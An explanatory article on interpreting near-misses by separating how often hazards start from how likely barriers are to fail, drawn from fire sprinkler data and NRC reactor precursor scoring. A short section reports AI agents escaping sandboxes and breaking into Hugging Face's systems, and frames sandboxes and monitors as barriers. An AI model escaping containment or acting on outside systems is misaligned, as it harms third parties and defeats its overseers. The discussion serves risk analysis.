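# Reading an AI near-miss: how often the hazard occurs and how likely the barriers were to fail

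## The two things a near-miss shows

A near-miss is an event that could have led to a specified accident or catastrophe but did not. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries study near-misses because the accidents they most want to prevent are too rare to count. If a sprinkler puts out a warehouse fire, for example, the event is evidence about both how often fires start there and how often sprinklers fail. The fire makes the warehouse look more dangerous, while the sprinkler's success makes it look safer. The owner needs to keep the two apart because they concern different quantities.

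American fire statistics report the number of fires separately from the success rate of sprinklers, and neither can be calculated from the other. The NFPA Journal (2022), the magazine of the National Fire Protection Association, reported that between 2015 and 2019 fire departments responded to an average of 51,000 structure fires a year where sprinklers were present. Sprinklers operated in 92% of the fires large enough to set them off and controlled the fire in 96% of the cases in which they operated, so they controlled about 88% of the fires large enough to set them off. According to the German inspection body VdS, the association's more recent figures for these three rates are 92%, 97% and 89%.

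### The terms

The fire in the warehouse is an initiating event, meaning an event that starts a possible accident sequence and requires the barriers to act. The *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), similarly describes an initiating event as one that "both challenges normal plant operation and requires successful mitigation".

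A barrier is anything designed to stop the sequence after it has started. It can be equipment, software, a monitor or a human response, so a sprinkler and a night guard with an extinguisher are both barriers. A rule that keeps petrol out of the warehouse is not a barrier in this sense, because it acts before any fire starts and makes initiating events rarer.

The end state is the outcome whose probability the analyst wants to know, here the loss of the building. The analyst has to name it at the start, because the same event can be an accident with respect to one end state and a near-miss with respect to another. Sandman (2014), in a column on safety communication, gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The accident heavily damaged the plant, but very little radiation escaped and nobody died. The public saw it as a serious accident and the industry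 saw it as a false alarm, while Sandman suspects that most safety professionals would call it a near-miss. Part of that disagreement disappears once everyone says which end state they mean.

Exposure is the amount of operation over which we count events. A count of two fires means little until we know whether they happened in one warehouse over a year or in a thousand warehouses over a decade. Dividing the number of initiating events by the exposure gives the initiating-event frequency, written λ (lambda).

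The barrier failure probability, p, is the chance that a barrier fails when an initiating event requires it to work, so only those events belong in the denominator. Using British data, the *Optimal Sprinkler Report* (2019) gives reasons for 879 fires at which sprinklers did not operate. In 370 of them the fire was in a part of the building that the system did not cover, in 115 it was too small to set the system off, and in 13 somebody put it out first. In only 57 fires, the system should have worked but did not. Counting all 879 as sprinkler failures would overstate the number of failures about fifteenfold.

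Even the figure of 57 depends on whether a system that was turned off counts as a failure. It leaves out 18 such fires, and adding them would raise the British count of failures by nearly a third. For the owner of a burning building, a sprinkler with its valve shut has failed, and the American statistics treat it that way. According to the NFPA Journal (2012), the most common reason for sprinklers failing to operate was that the system had been shut off before the fire.

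### From one fire to an accident frequency

An event tree is a diagram that follows an initiating event through the success or failure of each barrier to an end state. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of event trees, together with a companion method, to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. In a reactor tree, each sequence ends in either a safe recovery or core damage (NRC, *Event tree*).

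A tree for the warehouse needs only two barriers, the sprinkler and the fire brigade. A line labelled "fire starts" enters from the left and forks. On the upper branch, the sprinkler controls the fire and the line ends at "building saved". On the lower branch, the sprinkler fails and the line continues to a second fork, where the brigade arrives. If the brigade controls the fire, the line ends at "building saved". If it does not, the line ends at "building lost", which is the only one of the tree's three ends that is the accident.

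The frequency of the accident is the frequency of fires multiplied by the chance that a fire gets past everything:

accident frequency = λ × P(all barriers fail, given the initiating event)

Suppose the site has 2 fires a year, the sprinkler fails 1 time in 10, and the brigade fails 1 time in 20. If the two failures are independent, the accident frequency is 2 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 0.01 a year. The 200 fires expected in a century divide among the three ends of the tree: the sprinkler stops 180, the brigade stops 19, and one destroys the building.

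A fire that has just started has a 1 in 200 chance of destroying the building, so there are 199 near-misses for each accident. Some near-misses come closer to an accident than others. Once the sprinkler has failed, the chance of losing the building is 1 in 20. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2021) describes a precursor as an observed event that resembles an accident sequence cut short, and treats the probability of the rest of the sequence as an estimate of the defence that remained. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* scores reactor events by a similar probability, the conditional core damage probability.

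This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the barriers fail independently. Sprinklers and fire hoses may draw on the same water main. Suppose that a broken main causes one in five of the sprinkler's failures, that the brigade can do nothing in those fires, and that it still fails 1 time in 20 in all the others. The accident frequency becomes 2 × (0.02 + 0.08 × 0.05) = 0.048 a year, or one lost building every 21 years. That is nearly five times the earlier figure, although the sprinkler is as reliable as before. When several barriers fail for one shared reason, engineers call it common-cause failure. A share of one in five is high but plausible. For parallel lines of equipment within one reactor safety system, Ayoub and colleagues assume that between 2% and 20% of failures have a common cause.

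### Two ways to misread a near-miss

It is a mistake to treat every near-miss as almost an accident. In a century of the warehouse's logbook, that would mean counting 199 fires as narrow escapes, although the sprinkler stopped 180 of them. Sandman connects this mistake with a form of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of near-misses leaves an organisation "overdue" for an accident. If nothing about the site has changed, the next fire has the same 1 in 200 chance of becoming an accident as the last one.

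Hindsight makes near-misses even harder to interpret. Sandman observes that after an accident, experts and journalists look for earlier near-misses and almost always find some, but nobody catalogues the near-misses that weren't followed by an accident. To know whether an exploded tank's history was a warning, one would have to compare it with the histories of tanks that did not explode.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the American nuclear industry, explains in *Nuclear Near-Misses* that it applies the label to every reactor event that leads the NRC to send one of three kinds of special inspection team. The NRC and the industry object that the term is pejorative. The group's rule is consistent, since it neither adds nor omits events. But a yes-or-no label cannot distinguish an event that had a 1 in 20 chance of becoming a disaster from one that had a 1 in 20,000 chance, and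 the two sides would need to settle how likely disaster was in each case.

The opposite mistake is to treat a near-miss as proof that the system works. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near-miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near-miss as after a success. In further studies, people who knew of a near-miss chose riskier options than people who did not.

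People who relax after near-misses have some justification. Sandman points out that a safety professional usually has a rough idea of how many near-misses of a given kind occur for each accident, and so takes more near-misses to mean more accidents. A worker without that knowledge uses each near-miss to estimate the ratio. If the tank has almost exploded hundreds of times and never has, the worker reasonably concludes that the defences are good. In the formula's terms, the professional takes p as known and learns about λ, while the worker learns about p. But the worker overlooks that hundreds of near-explosions also mean a very high λ, and the accident frequency depends on both.

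Dillon and Tinsley, however, doubt that their participants were sensibly revising their estimates in this way. They concluded that the near-miss lowered the feeling of risk without necessarily lowering the probability that people put on failure. How a near-miss is described also seems to matter. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people underestimate later dangers when they interpret a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur. By Sandman's account of this research, emphasizing how well people coped substantially reduces precautions, while emphasizing luck leads people to take about as many precautions as if they had heard of no near-miss.

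The analysis also needs to treat luck separately. If the warehouse fire dies out because the nearest pallets happen to be damp, no barrier has succeeded. The event still counts towards λ, but it is no evidence that the sprinkler works. Even when the sprinkler does put out a fire, one success is weak evidence of its reliability, because a sprinkler that fails 1 time in 10 puts out most fires, and so does one that fails 1 time in 1,000. Telling the two apart takes many fires and some statistical updating.

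### Equal danger, unequal counts

Near-miss counts on their own can mislead badly. The two systems in the table have the same accident frequency as the warehouse.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events a year (λ) | 200 | 0.2 |
| Chance that all barriers fail | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Accidents a year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Near-misses expected in ten years | about 2,000 | about 2 |
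| Chance of an accident within ten years | about 10% | about 10% |

Systems A and B are equally likely to have an accident next year, and after ten years, most likely, neither has had one. An inspector who treats each near-miss as almost an accident will wrongly rank A as a thousand times more dangerous than B. Another, impressed that A's barriers have held two thousand times in a row, will wrongly rank A as much safer. The systems do differ in how dangerous each near-miss was, since a single near-miss in B was a thousand times more likely to end in an accident than one in A.

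The two systems probably need different repairs. Halving either λ or p halves the accident frequency in both. But A's barriers already fail only once in 20,000 demands and may be hard to improve, while its 200 initiating events a year suggest something upstream that is worth fixing. In B, initiating events are already rare and the barriers are poor. With only one event every five years, B's short logbook gives its operators very little practical evidence of how poor the barriers are.

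Fixing a sprinkler system is an example of the second kind of repair. If sprinklers usually fail because someone shut the system off, the remedy is to lock or monitor the valve, which doesn't change the number of fires. The type of pipe also matters. In the American data that VdS cites, dry-pipe systems, which hold air in the pipes until a sprinkler opens, failed to activate in 14% of fires, compared with 7% for systems that keep water in the pipes. New wiring, by contrast, would reduce the number of fires without making the sprinklers more reliable.

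### AI agents outside their sandboxes

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking a series of actions with software tools, such as running code or sending requests over a network. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. The same split is needed for an AI near-miss in which an agent gets out of its sandbox and acts on outside systems without causing a catastrophe. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this happened in July 2026, when the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

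Computer security already uses a version of this split. Jackson and colleagues describe Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which divides cyber risk into the frequency of threat events, the vulnerability of the target and the size of the loss. The frequency corresponds to λ and the vulnerability to p.

People working on AI governance have not yet agreed on whether to record near-misses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes the definitions of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Under these, an "AI incident" is an event that led to harm, and an "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Union's AI Act ties its "serious incident" to harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports,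 also accepts near-harm. They add that mature high-risk industries monitor near-misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

Biology laboratories are a closer parallel to the sandbox. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), the US National Institutes of Health counts any escape of an organism from containment as an incident, even if nobody came close to falling ill. This rule provides the count of escapes needed to estimate λ, without anyone first having to judge how dangerous each escape was.

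Drawing the event tree is harder for an agent than for a warehouse. Jackson and colleagues note that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail, an assumption that fits AI systems in open-ended environments poorly. Analysts even have to choose where the tree starts. If it starts when the agent first tries to get out, the sandbox is the first barrier, and every failed attempt is a near-miss. If it starts at the escape, there are fewer initiating events, and the only barriers left are those beyond the sandbox, such as monitors, the defences of outside systems and the people who respond. Either choice can work, as long as λ and p both use the same starting point.

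## How the US nuclear regulator scores a near-miss

Since 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has scored near-misses at American reactors through its Accident Sequence Precursor Program. After a serious event, the program's analysts enter what went wrong into a computer model of the plant and calculate how likely the event was to lead to core damage, which happens when the fuel overheats because the plant can no longer cool it. When the event was an initiating event, such as a loss of outside power, the score depends only on how likely the barriers were to fail, not on how often such events occur.

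### From plant reports to precursors

The program grew out of a review of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. In 1978 the review group, known as the Lewis Committee, recommended that the NRC make more use of operating data. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the committee wanted analysts to examine precursors as they occurred, using the same kind of analysis as the study. The NRC set up the program the following year. A special inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island then similarly concluded that utilities and the NRC had to evaluate operating experience systematically across the whole industry.

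The program works mainly from the event reports that plants must send to the NRC. Staff at the Idaho National Laboratory, an NRC contractor, read the reports and forward any that meet at least one of a list of criteria, such as an unplanned shutdown with complications, a loss of outside power, or the failure of a safety system. They can also forward any other event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. An NRC analyst then looks at each event, often starting with a simple calculation that uses pessimistic assumptions. If even that gives a very low score, the analyst can stop. Otherwise the event gets a detailed analysis, which a second analyst checks. If the event proves to be a precursor, the plant's operator has 30 days to comment.

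The NRC also makes a faster estimate of the same kind within several days of an event, to help decide what sort of inspection team to send. The Union of Concerned Scientists bases its near-miss label on those teams. The precursor program takes longer and covers everything that was wrong with the plant at the time, whether or not anyone was at fault.

An event is a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if its score is at least 1 in 1,000. The NRC also calls a score of 1 in 10,000 or more "important". Its 2013 staff paper *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* explains this threshold by noting that one such event generally carries a higher probability of core damage than most plants' risk models estimate for a whole year.

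Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 plant reports for 2024. The first screening removed 141, and analysts examined the other 24. Nine were precursors, and an inspection uncovered a tenth that the plant had not reported. The NRC published the next edition, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026), in June 2026. According to the Federal Register (2026), no event at a commercial nuclear plant in the 2025 fiscal year met the criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", a category that the NRC reports to Congress. That report includes significant precursors, so there were probably none that year. The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list is from 2002, at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio.

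Between 2015 and 2024 the program found 74 precursors, its lowest total for any ten-year period. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the combined risk. A simple count would give each of those two the same weight as any other precursor.

The thresholds also vary between plants, so the scores are more informative than the precursor label. For initiating events, the NRC raises the lower threshold at some plants so that routine shutdowns do not qualify. It sets the threshold at the score the plant would get for permanently losing its normal means of removing heat, which is 18 in a million at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. Hunter reports that a transformer fire and shutdown at Waterford in March 2024 scored 6 in a million and was not a precursor, while a loss of outside power at the South Texas plant that July scored 4 in a million and was one.

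### Why barriers that worked can still fail in the model

The score for an initiating event is the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the probability that the core would have been damaged given that event and the observed failures. The plant model contains event trees for many initiating events, along with a normal failure probability for each important pump, valve, generator and operator action. The analyst changes some of these numbers to represent a real event.

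The NRC's current handbook, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), gives the procedure. The analyst sets the probability of the initiating event that occurred to 1 and that of every other initiating event to 0, then marks equipment that failed during the event as "failed". Everything that worked or was not needed keeps its normal probability of failure. The model then adds up the probabilities of all the remaining paths to core damage.

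Setting the initiating event to 1 takes λ out of the calculation. The NRC tells analysts who are scoring an event not to use it to revise the estimate of how often such events happen, because the aim is to find the significance of something that has already occurred.

The NRC uses a "failure memory approach", in which the analyst treats observed failures as certain but still assigns a chance of failure to barriers known to have worked. In every near-miss, some barrier stopped the sequence before core damage. If the analyst treated that success as certain too, the barrier would have no chance of failing and every near-miss would score zero, even one in which a single worn pump had kept the core cool.

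The rule covers people as well as equipment. For example, an operator sent to check a pump after a reactor shuts down may find an oil leak and stop the pump while the damage is repairable. The NRC still requires the analyst to consider the chance that the operator would have arrived too late to save the pump.

Ignoring a success usually loses little information, because one success is weak evidence of a barrier's reliability. A CCDP is best understood as the share of repetitions that would end in core damage if the same event happened many times, with the same equipment broken each time.

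### An example with two diesel generators

A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, and many of the pumps that cool it need electricity. Suppose a storm cuts a hypothetical plant off from the grid. The plant has two diesel generators, and either one can power the pumps. Each fails with probability 0.03, and 5% of those failures have a cause that disables both generators at once. If both fail, the crew must restore power from another source before the fuel overheats, and the probability that they fail to do so is 0.1.

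The figure of 0.03 is realistic. An NRC worked example uses 0.027 for the probability that an emergency diesel generator starts but fails to keep running.

Suppose first that both generators work during the storm. Under the failure memory rule, the analyst still gives both of them their normal chance of failing. Of each generator's 0.03, a share of 0.0015 comes from causes that disable both and 0.0285 from causes of its own, so:

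P(both generators fail) = 0.0015 + 0.0285 × 0.0285 ≈ 0.0023

CCDP = 0.0023 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00023

In 100,000 such storms, both generators would fail about 231 times, 150 times from a shared cause and 81 times by coincidence. In about 23 of these cases, the crew would not restore power in time. Shared causes produce nearly two-thirds of the double failures, even though they account for only 5% of each generator's failures.

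Now suppose one generator fails when the storm hits, and the other starts and keeps the pumps running. The analyst sets the first generator to "failed" and gives the second a failure probability of about 0.077, which is explained below. The CCDP is then 0.077 × 0.1, or about 0.0077. That is 1 in 130, roughly 33 times the score for the storm in which both generators worked, and well above the threshold for a significant precursor, even though the core never lost cooling.

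The example plant is much more fragile than a real one because it leaves out most of a real plant's barriers, such as steam-driven pumps and portable emergency equipment. Even with both generators working, its score is nearly 60 times that of the South Texas event. But the pattern is the same at real plants. The NRC observes that a loss of outside power is not usually an important precursor by itself. Those that score highly tend to involve safety equipment that also failed or was out of service.

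A 1996 event at the Catawba plant in South Carolina resembles the second storm. A transformer shorted out during a storm and the plant's second reactor lost outside power. Both diesel generators started, but a breaker failed to close, so one of them could not supply its part of the safety equipment. Operators closed the breaker after 2 hours and 25 minutes. The NRC gave the event a CCDP of 0.002, which made it a significant precursor.

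### One failure raises the probability of another

In the example, the failure of one generator raises the other's failure probability from 0.03 to 0.077. The probability rises because the first failure is evidence that something may be wrong with both generators, not because it damaged the second. Out of 1,000 failures of the first generator, 50 have a shared cause that also makes the second fail. In the other 950, the second fails independently about 27 times, for a total of 77 in 1,000.

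A generator that is out of service for planned maintenance is as useless in a storm as one that failed, but its outage doesn't suggest that its twin is more likely to fail. The twin's failure probability stays at 0.03, so the CCDP is 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003, less than half the score for a generator that failed.

The NRC makes the same point with a plant that has three generators and needs only one. The table compares the invented plant's scores with the probability that common-cause failures leave the NRC's plant without a working generator.

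| State of the generators | Invented plant: CCDP | NRC's three-generator plant: probability of losing all three through common-cause failures |
|---|---|---|
| None known to be out of service | 0.00023 | 0.00010 |
| One in planned maintenance | 0.0030 | 0.00025 |
| One observed to fail | 0.0077 | 0.0039 |

In the NRC's example, one observed failure multiplies the common-cause probability by about 37, while planned maintenance multiplies it by only 2.4.

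The invented example uses the beta factor model, which has one percentage for shared causes and assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. The NRC normally uses a more detailed method, the alpha factor model, which estimates separately how often exactly two components fail together, how often exactly three do, and so on. The NRC's figures for the three generators imply that about 1.4% of a given generator's failures have a shared cause, so the 5% in the invented example is rather high.

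The invented plant's CCDP after one generator failure depends heavily on the percentage chosen. It runs from about 0.005 to 0.022 over the 2% to 20% range that Ayoub and colleagues assume, and would be 0.003 if the analyst assumed that the generators failed independently.

After one generator fails, engineers will often test the other. The NRC does not accept a successful test as a reason to drop the adjustment, though it acknowledges that people often cite one because it seems to rule out a shared cause. Even after an observed failure, the other component will probably work, so engineers should expect the test to succeed. In the invented plant, the second generator would pass 92 times in 100.

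The NRC's other reason is that an organisational failing can affect more than one machine. If poor maintenance broke the first generator, it could also break a different part of the second one next month. Common-cause probabilities are one of the few parts of a plant model that reflect the effects of bad management, and the NRC says they do so only approximately.

The test is evidence about the second generator's condition on the day of the event, and anyone asking whether both generators were broken during that storm should use it. But a CCDP describes repetitions of the storm, and the second generator would work in most of those too. Giving credit for the test would bring the successes back into the calculation and push the score towards zero.

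The NRC concedes that its adjustment can be too large or too small in a given case, but argues that making no adjustment would always understate the risk. It allows rare exceptions, such as when a plant has a defence against shared failures that goes beyond normal industry practice.

### When a barrier was broken and nothing happened

Many precursors involve no initiating event at all. In the 2024 report, eight of the ten were periods in which a piece of safety equipment did not work properly and nothing happened that required it. The NRC calls this a degraded condition and scores it by the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP), the extra probability of core damage that the condition added while it lasted. For a single type of initiating event:

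ΔCDP = λ × duration × (CCDP with the barrier degraded − normal CCDP)

Suppose that one of the invented plant's generators is broken for 30 days, that the grid stays up throughout, and that the plant loses outside power on average 0.03 times a year. Then:

ΔCDP = 0.03 × 30/365 × (0.0077 − 0.00023) ≈ 0.000018

The first two factors give the chance of losing outside power during those 30 days, about 1 in 400. The bracket gives the increase in the probability of core damage if that had happened. The formula subtracts the normal CCDP because the plant would have run that much risk even with both generators working. A full analysis repeats this calculation for every kind of initiating event in which the broken equipment would have mattered, then adds the results.

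The duration is often uncertain because a standby generator, for example, can stop working weeks before anyone tries to start it. If the fault dates from the last time the generator ran successfully, the NRC counts the whole period since then. If the generator deteriorated gradually and nobody can tell when it became unusable, the NRC counts half that period. In both cases it normally adds the time spent on repairs.

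This choice could change the official result for the invented plant. When inspectors trace a degraded condition to poor performance by the operator, the NRC gives the finding a colour. Green is below 1 in a million, white is 1 to 10 in a million, yellow is 10 to 100 in a million, and red starts at 100 in a million. Thirty days without a generator scores 18 in a million, which is yellow, while fifteen days scores 9 in a million, which is white. The precursor program often adopts these colours instead of making its own calculation, and eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came from inspection findings.

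The NRC also usually limits the duration to one year, even if the fault has been there since the plant was built. The score for an old design error can therefore be much lower than the total risk it has created. Analysts note the longer duration separately.

### When both calculations apply

Suppose the generator has already been broken for 30 days when the storm arrives. The analyst can then calculate both a CCDP of 0.0077 and a ΔCDP of 0.000018, and the NRC records the higher figure. Adding the two would count the broken generator twice, because the CCDP already includes its failure.

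The CCDP can also be the lower of the two. Suppose the reactor shuts down for a minor reason while the grid is working, and this shutdown has a CCDP of 0.000001. Nobody needs the broken generator that day, so the 30 days in which it could not have run are the more serious part of the event, and the recorded score would be 0.000018.

Taking the higher figure means that the same generator, broken for the same 30 days, scores about 400 times more if a storm happens to cut off the power. The difference is due to the weather, since the plant's maintenance is the same in both cases.

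The ΔCDP is more useful for judging the operator's maintenance, because the operator does not control storms. The NRC's inspection process follows this logic and uses the ΔCDP when an operator's mistake did not cause the initiating event. The CCDP is more useful for finding out how close the plant came to core damage.

At the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas, the two approaches gave noticeably different results for the same event. In January 2012, several electrical faults shut down the reactor and then cut its outside power for two to three hours. According to the NRC, the precursor program gave the event a CCDP of 0.0005. The inspection process assessed the loss of a transformer as a degraded condition and reached a yellow finding, meaning a score between 0.00001 and 0.0001.

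### What the scores leave out

Because a CCDP leaves out λ, it can be the same at two plants that are not equally safe. A second plant might have the same generators and crew as the invented one but a poor connection to the grid, and lose outside power 0.3 times a year instead of 0.03. A storm in which both generators work would have a CCDP of 0.00023 at either plant. But the expected frequency of core damage from losses of outside power would be about 0.000007 a year at the first plant and 0.00007 at the second. Improving the grid connection would make the second plant much safer without changing the CCDP of a given power loss.

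Unlike the CCDP, the ΔCDP contains λ, so the two measures are awkward to compare. The NRC uses the same threshold, 1 in 1,000, to label an event significant on either measure. A CCDP of 1 in 1,000 means the plant had that chance of core damage once the event had begun. A ΔCDP of 1 in 1,000 also accounts for how unlikely the initiating event was. To estimate an accident rate from a set of scores, an analyst needs to add the number of events and the exposure.

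Both measures also depend on the plant model, so a path to core damage that is missing from the model adds nothing to the score. The NRC added earthquakes to all its plant models by the end of 2017 and high winds in 2020. As of 2024, most of the models still did not include fires or floods that start inside the plant. When a missing hazard might matter, the analyst looks for other evidence, such as the operator's own risk studies, and makes a rougher judgement.

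In October 2010 a valve failure disabled part of a cooling system at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. No fire occurred, but the plant's procedures for certain fires required operators to cut off much of its power, and with the valve broken the plant could not have recovered from that. The NRC gave the condition a score of 0.0007. Fires accounted for most of that score, so an analysis that left them out would have missed most of the danger.

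Another gap is that the models usually account for common-cause failure only among similar components in the same system. In 1998, at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the packing that seals the pumps failed in both the electric and the steam-driven pumps of a backup cooling system. Having two kinds of pump is supposed to protect against such joint failures. The NRC nevertheless advises against modelling shared parts of this kind explicitly, because there is too little data to estimate the probabilities well. It also accepts that leaving out shared causes between different systems makes the models' risk estimates too low.

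Plants do not usually have to file an event report when only one of a system's parallel lines of equipment fails. Analysts can therefore miss two faults that overlap in different systems, although they also look for such cases in inspection reports and by talking to the NRC's regional staff.

A real event can also expose a path that nobody had properly considered. The Byron plant in Illinois lost outside power in January 2012 after one of the three phases of its supply failed. A design weakness kept emergency power from reaching the safety equipment until the operators acted, and the main danger was that they would not recognise what had happened. The NRC gave the event a CCDP of 0.0001. An event tree that assumed the generators would always take over automatically would have had no branch for this failure and would have scored the event too low. One of the program's stated aims is to correct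 the plant models using what analysts learn from such events.

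## Two events at the Davis-Besse reactor

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio appears seven times on the NRC's list of significant precursors, the events that scored at least 1 in 1,000. In September 1977 a valve stuck open, the reactor lost cooling water, and the operators misread their instruments before they found the leak. In February 2002 an inspection found that acid had eaten deep into the reactor's lid, although nothing had yet broken. The NRC scored the first event at 1 in 1,000 and the second at 6 in 1,000.

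### A relief valve sticks open

At Davis-Besse, hot water circulates through the core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling, and steam generators pass its heat to a second water circuit. A tank of water and steam, called the pressurizer, keeps the pressure steady. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank lets steam out. If the relief valve sticks open, operators can close a second valve, the block valve.

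On the evening of 24 September 1977, the plant was about half a year old and running at 9.5% of full power. It was not generating electricity because operators had shut down the turbine to repair a steam leak. *Report on Depressurization Event* (1977), by the reactor's maker, Babcock & Wilcox, gives the times of many of the steps to the second.

At 21:34:20 a false signal partly triggered a control system, which cut off feedwater to one of the two steam generators. Feedwater carries away the reactor's heat. Within a minute, the water level in that steam generator fell far enough to trigger the system fully, and it cut off the normal feedwater to both. Two backup pumps started, but one ran too slowly to feed its steam generator. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, and the rising pressure opened the relief valve. The valve opened and closed nine times in quick succession, then stuck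 open.

The NRC's *Current Events* (1977), a bulletin on operating experience, traced the rapid cycling to a missing relay and concluded that the cycling broke part of the valve. There may have been another fault. According to the plant's follow-up, filed with the Babcock & Wilcox report, the repaired valve stuck again in an October test, and technicians found an internal clearance of half the desired minimum.

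The operators shut the reactor down by hand at 21:36:07. About a minute later, low pressure automatically started the high-pressure injection pumps, which replace lost water. The water level in the pressurizer then began to rise, and at 21:40:34 the operators switched the pumps off.

This was a mistake, because when the pressurizer leaks at the top, its water level no longer reliably shows how much water the reactor has. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer. The gauge went off the top of its scale while the reactor was still losing water.

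At about 21:55, 21 minutes after the false signal, the operators found the open valve and closed the block valve. The NRC's later precursor sheet, *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, gives the delay as about 25 minutes. The operators ran an injection pump again for about five minutes from 22:23 and had the plant under control by 22:31.

### The same sequence at Three Mile Island

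Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, a very similar sequence damaged the core of another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The table draws on the Babcock & Wilcox report, the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary*, and a Davis-Besse supervisor's account, described below.

| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
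| Power at the start | 9.5% | Near full power |
| First failure | False signal cuts off feedwater | Main feedwater pump fails |
| Relief valve | Opens and sticks | Opens and sticks |
| Reactor shutdown | By hand, within two minutes | Automatic, within seconds |
| Misleading indication | Pressurizer level rises as the reactor loses water | Instruments suggest too much water, and that the valve is closed |
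| Injection pumps | Operators switch them off after about three minutes | Operators switch them off early in the event |
| Time the valve stayed open | About 20 minutes | More than 2 hours |
| Core | Undamaged | Damaged |

Feedwater failed for different reasons at the two plants, but at both, a valve then stuck, the water level misled the crew, and the crew stopped the injection. The important differences were the reactor's power and how long the crew took to find the leak.

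Fuel gives off more heat after shutdown if the reactor has been running at higher power. Davis-Besse had much less heat to remove, so its operators had longer to find their mistake. The low power was luck, because no barrier had kept it down, but a barrier did work when the operators found the valve. Because the two events differed in both respects, comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed to the better outcome.

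### How often such a leak would start

The implications of the 1977 event for λ depend on where the event tree begins. The NRC sheet contains two trees. One starts with the false signal, so the closing of the relief valve is one of the barriers. The other starts with a small loss of coolant, so the stuck valve is the initiating event.

False signals were evidently common at the new plant. According to the plant's follow-up, another one closed a feedwater valve again on 23 October, 29 days after the first. This time the control system worked as designed. The October event would probably have been left out of a list of near-misses, but it counts as much as the September one in estimating how often false signals occur.

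The second tree was the useful one for other plants. Classified as a small leak from the top of the pressurizer, the Davis-Besse event showed that such leaks happen and can do so within months of a plant's start. Anyone who had classified it as a false signal would have seen little in it that applied to Three Mile Island, which had no false signal of this kind.

These leaks continued after 1979. The NRC's list includes pressurizer relief valves that stuck open at Crystal River in Florida in 1980, at Davis-Besse again in 1985 and at Turkey Point in Florida in 1986. None of these events damaged the core. At Crystal River, about 70% of one set of instruments had failed or become inaccurate, and the operator left the injection running because there was too little information to justify stopping it. The crews of 1977 and 1979 had got that decision wrong, but one correct decision is only weak evidence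 that operators had improved.

### What the event showed about the operators

In 1977 the operators failed to keep the injection running but did find the leak. The failure was more informative than the success because its cause would have affected other crews.

Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that night, says in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that all five licensed operators involved went along with stopping the pumps. Babcock & Wilcox had trained them never to let injection fill the pressurizer completely, and an operator who broke the rule would fail the company's certification exam. The rule suited leaks lower in the system, where pressure and water level fall together. Nobody had taught the crew that a leak at the top would make the level rise.

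Derivan has a stake in this argument because he shared in the decision he was defending. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that the Davis-Besse operators had "improperly interfered" with the injection. But the two accounts are compatible, because the operators' training called for the wrong action.

If the training was the cause, this was a common-cause failure. The five people had learned the same rule, so they were not independent checks, and crews at other plants with the same training would probably do the same. When a single generator fails, engineers have to guess whether its twin has the same fault. Here the reason for the failure was known, so one event was strong evidence about every crew that had learned the rule.

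The success is harder to generalise from. The introduction to Derivan's account attributes the recovery to his sudden realisation of what was happening, and another supervisor might have taken longer. Derivan says the crew were reluctant to restart the injection even after they understood that the gauge was misleading.

The score of 0.001 is probably too low. Neither of the NRC's trees has a separate branch for operators switching off working pumps, and the sheet's summary of the event does not mention this mistake. Under the failure memory approach, an analyst would treat the mistake as certain, so the CCDP would be roughly the chance that the crew neither closed the block valve nor restarted the injection in time. A score of 0.001 would then mean that the crew recovered in 999 cases out of 1,000, which seems optimistic, even at low power, because their training was misleading them.

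The trees have no branch for the reactor's power level either. The NRC has sometimes accounted for a plant happening to be in a safer state when an event occurred. When the St. Lucie plant in Florida lost outside power in 1979 while shut down, the analysts assumed a 0.75 probability that the event could have happened with the reactor running.

Hindsight makes the 1977 event look more prominent than it was. The NRC's list has eight significant precursors from that year, and the September event at Davis-Besse ties for the lowest score among them. To single it out, a reader would have had to look beyond the scores and notice why the operators stopped the pumps.

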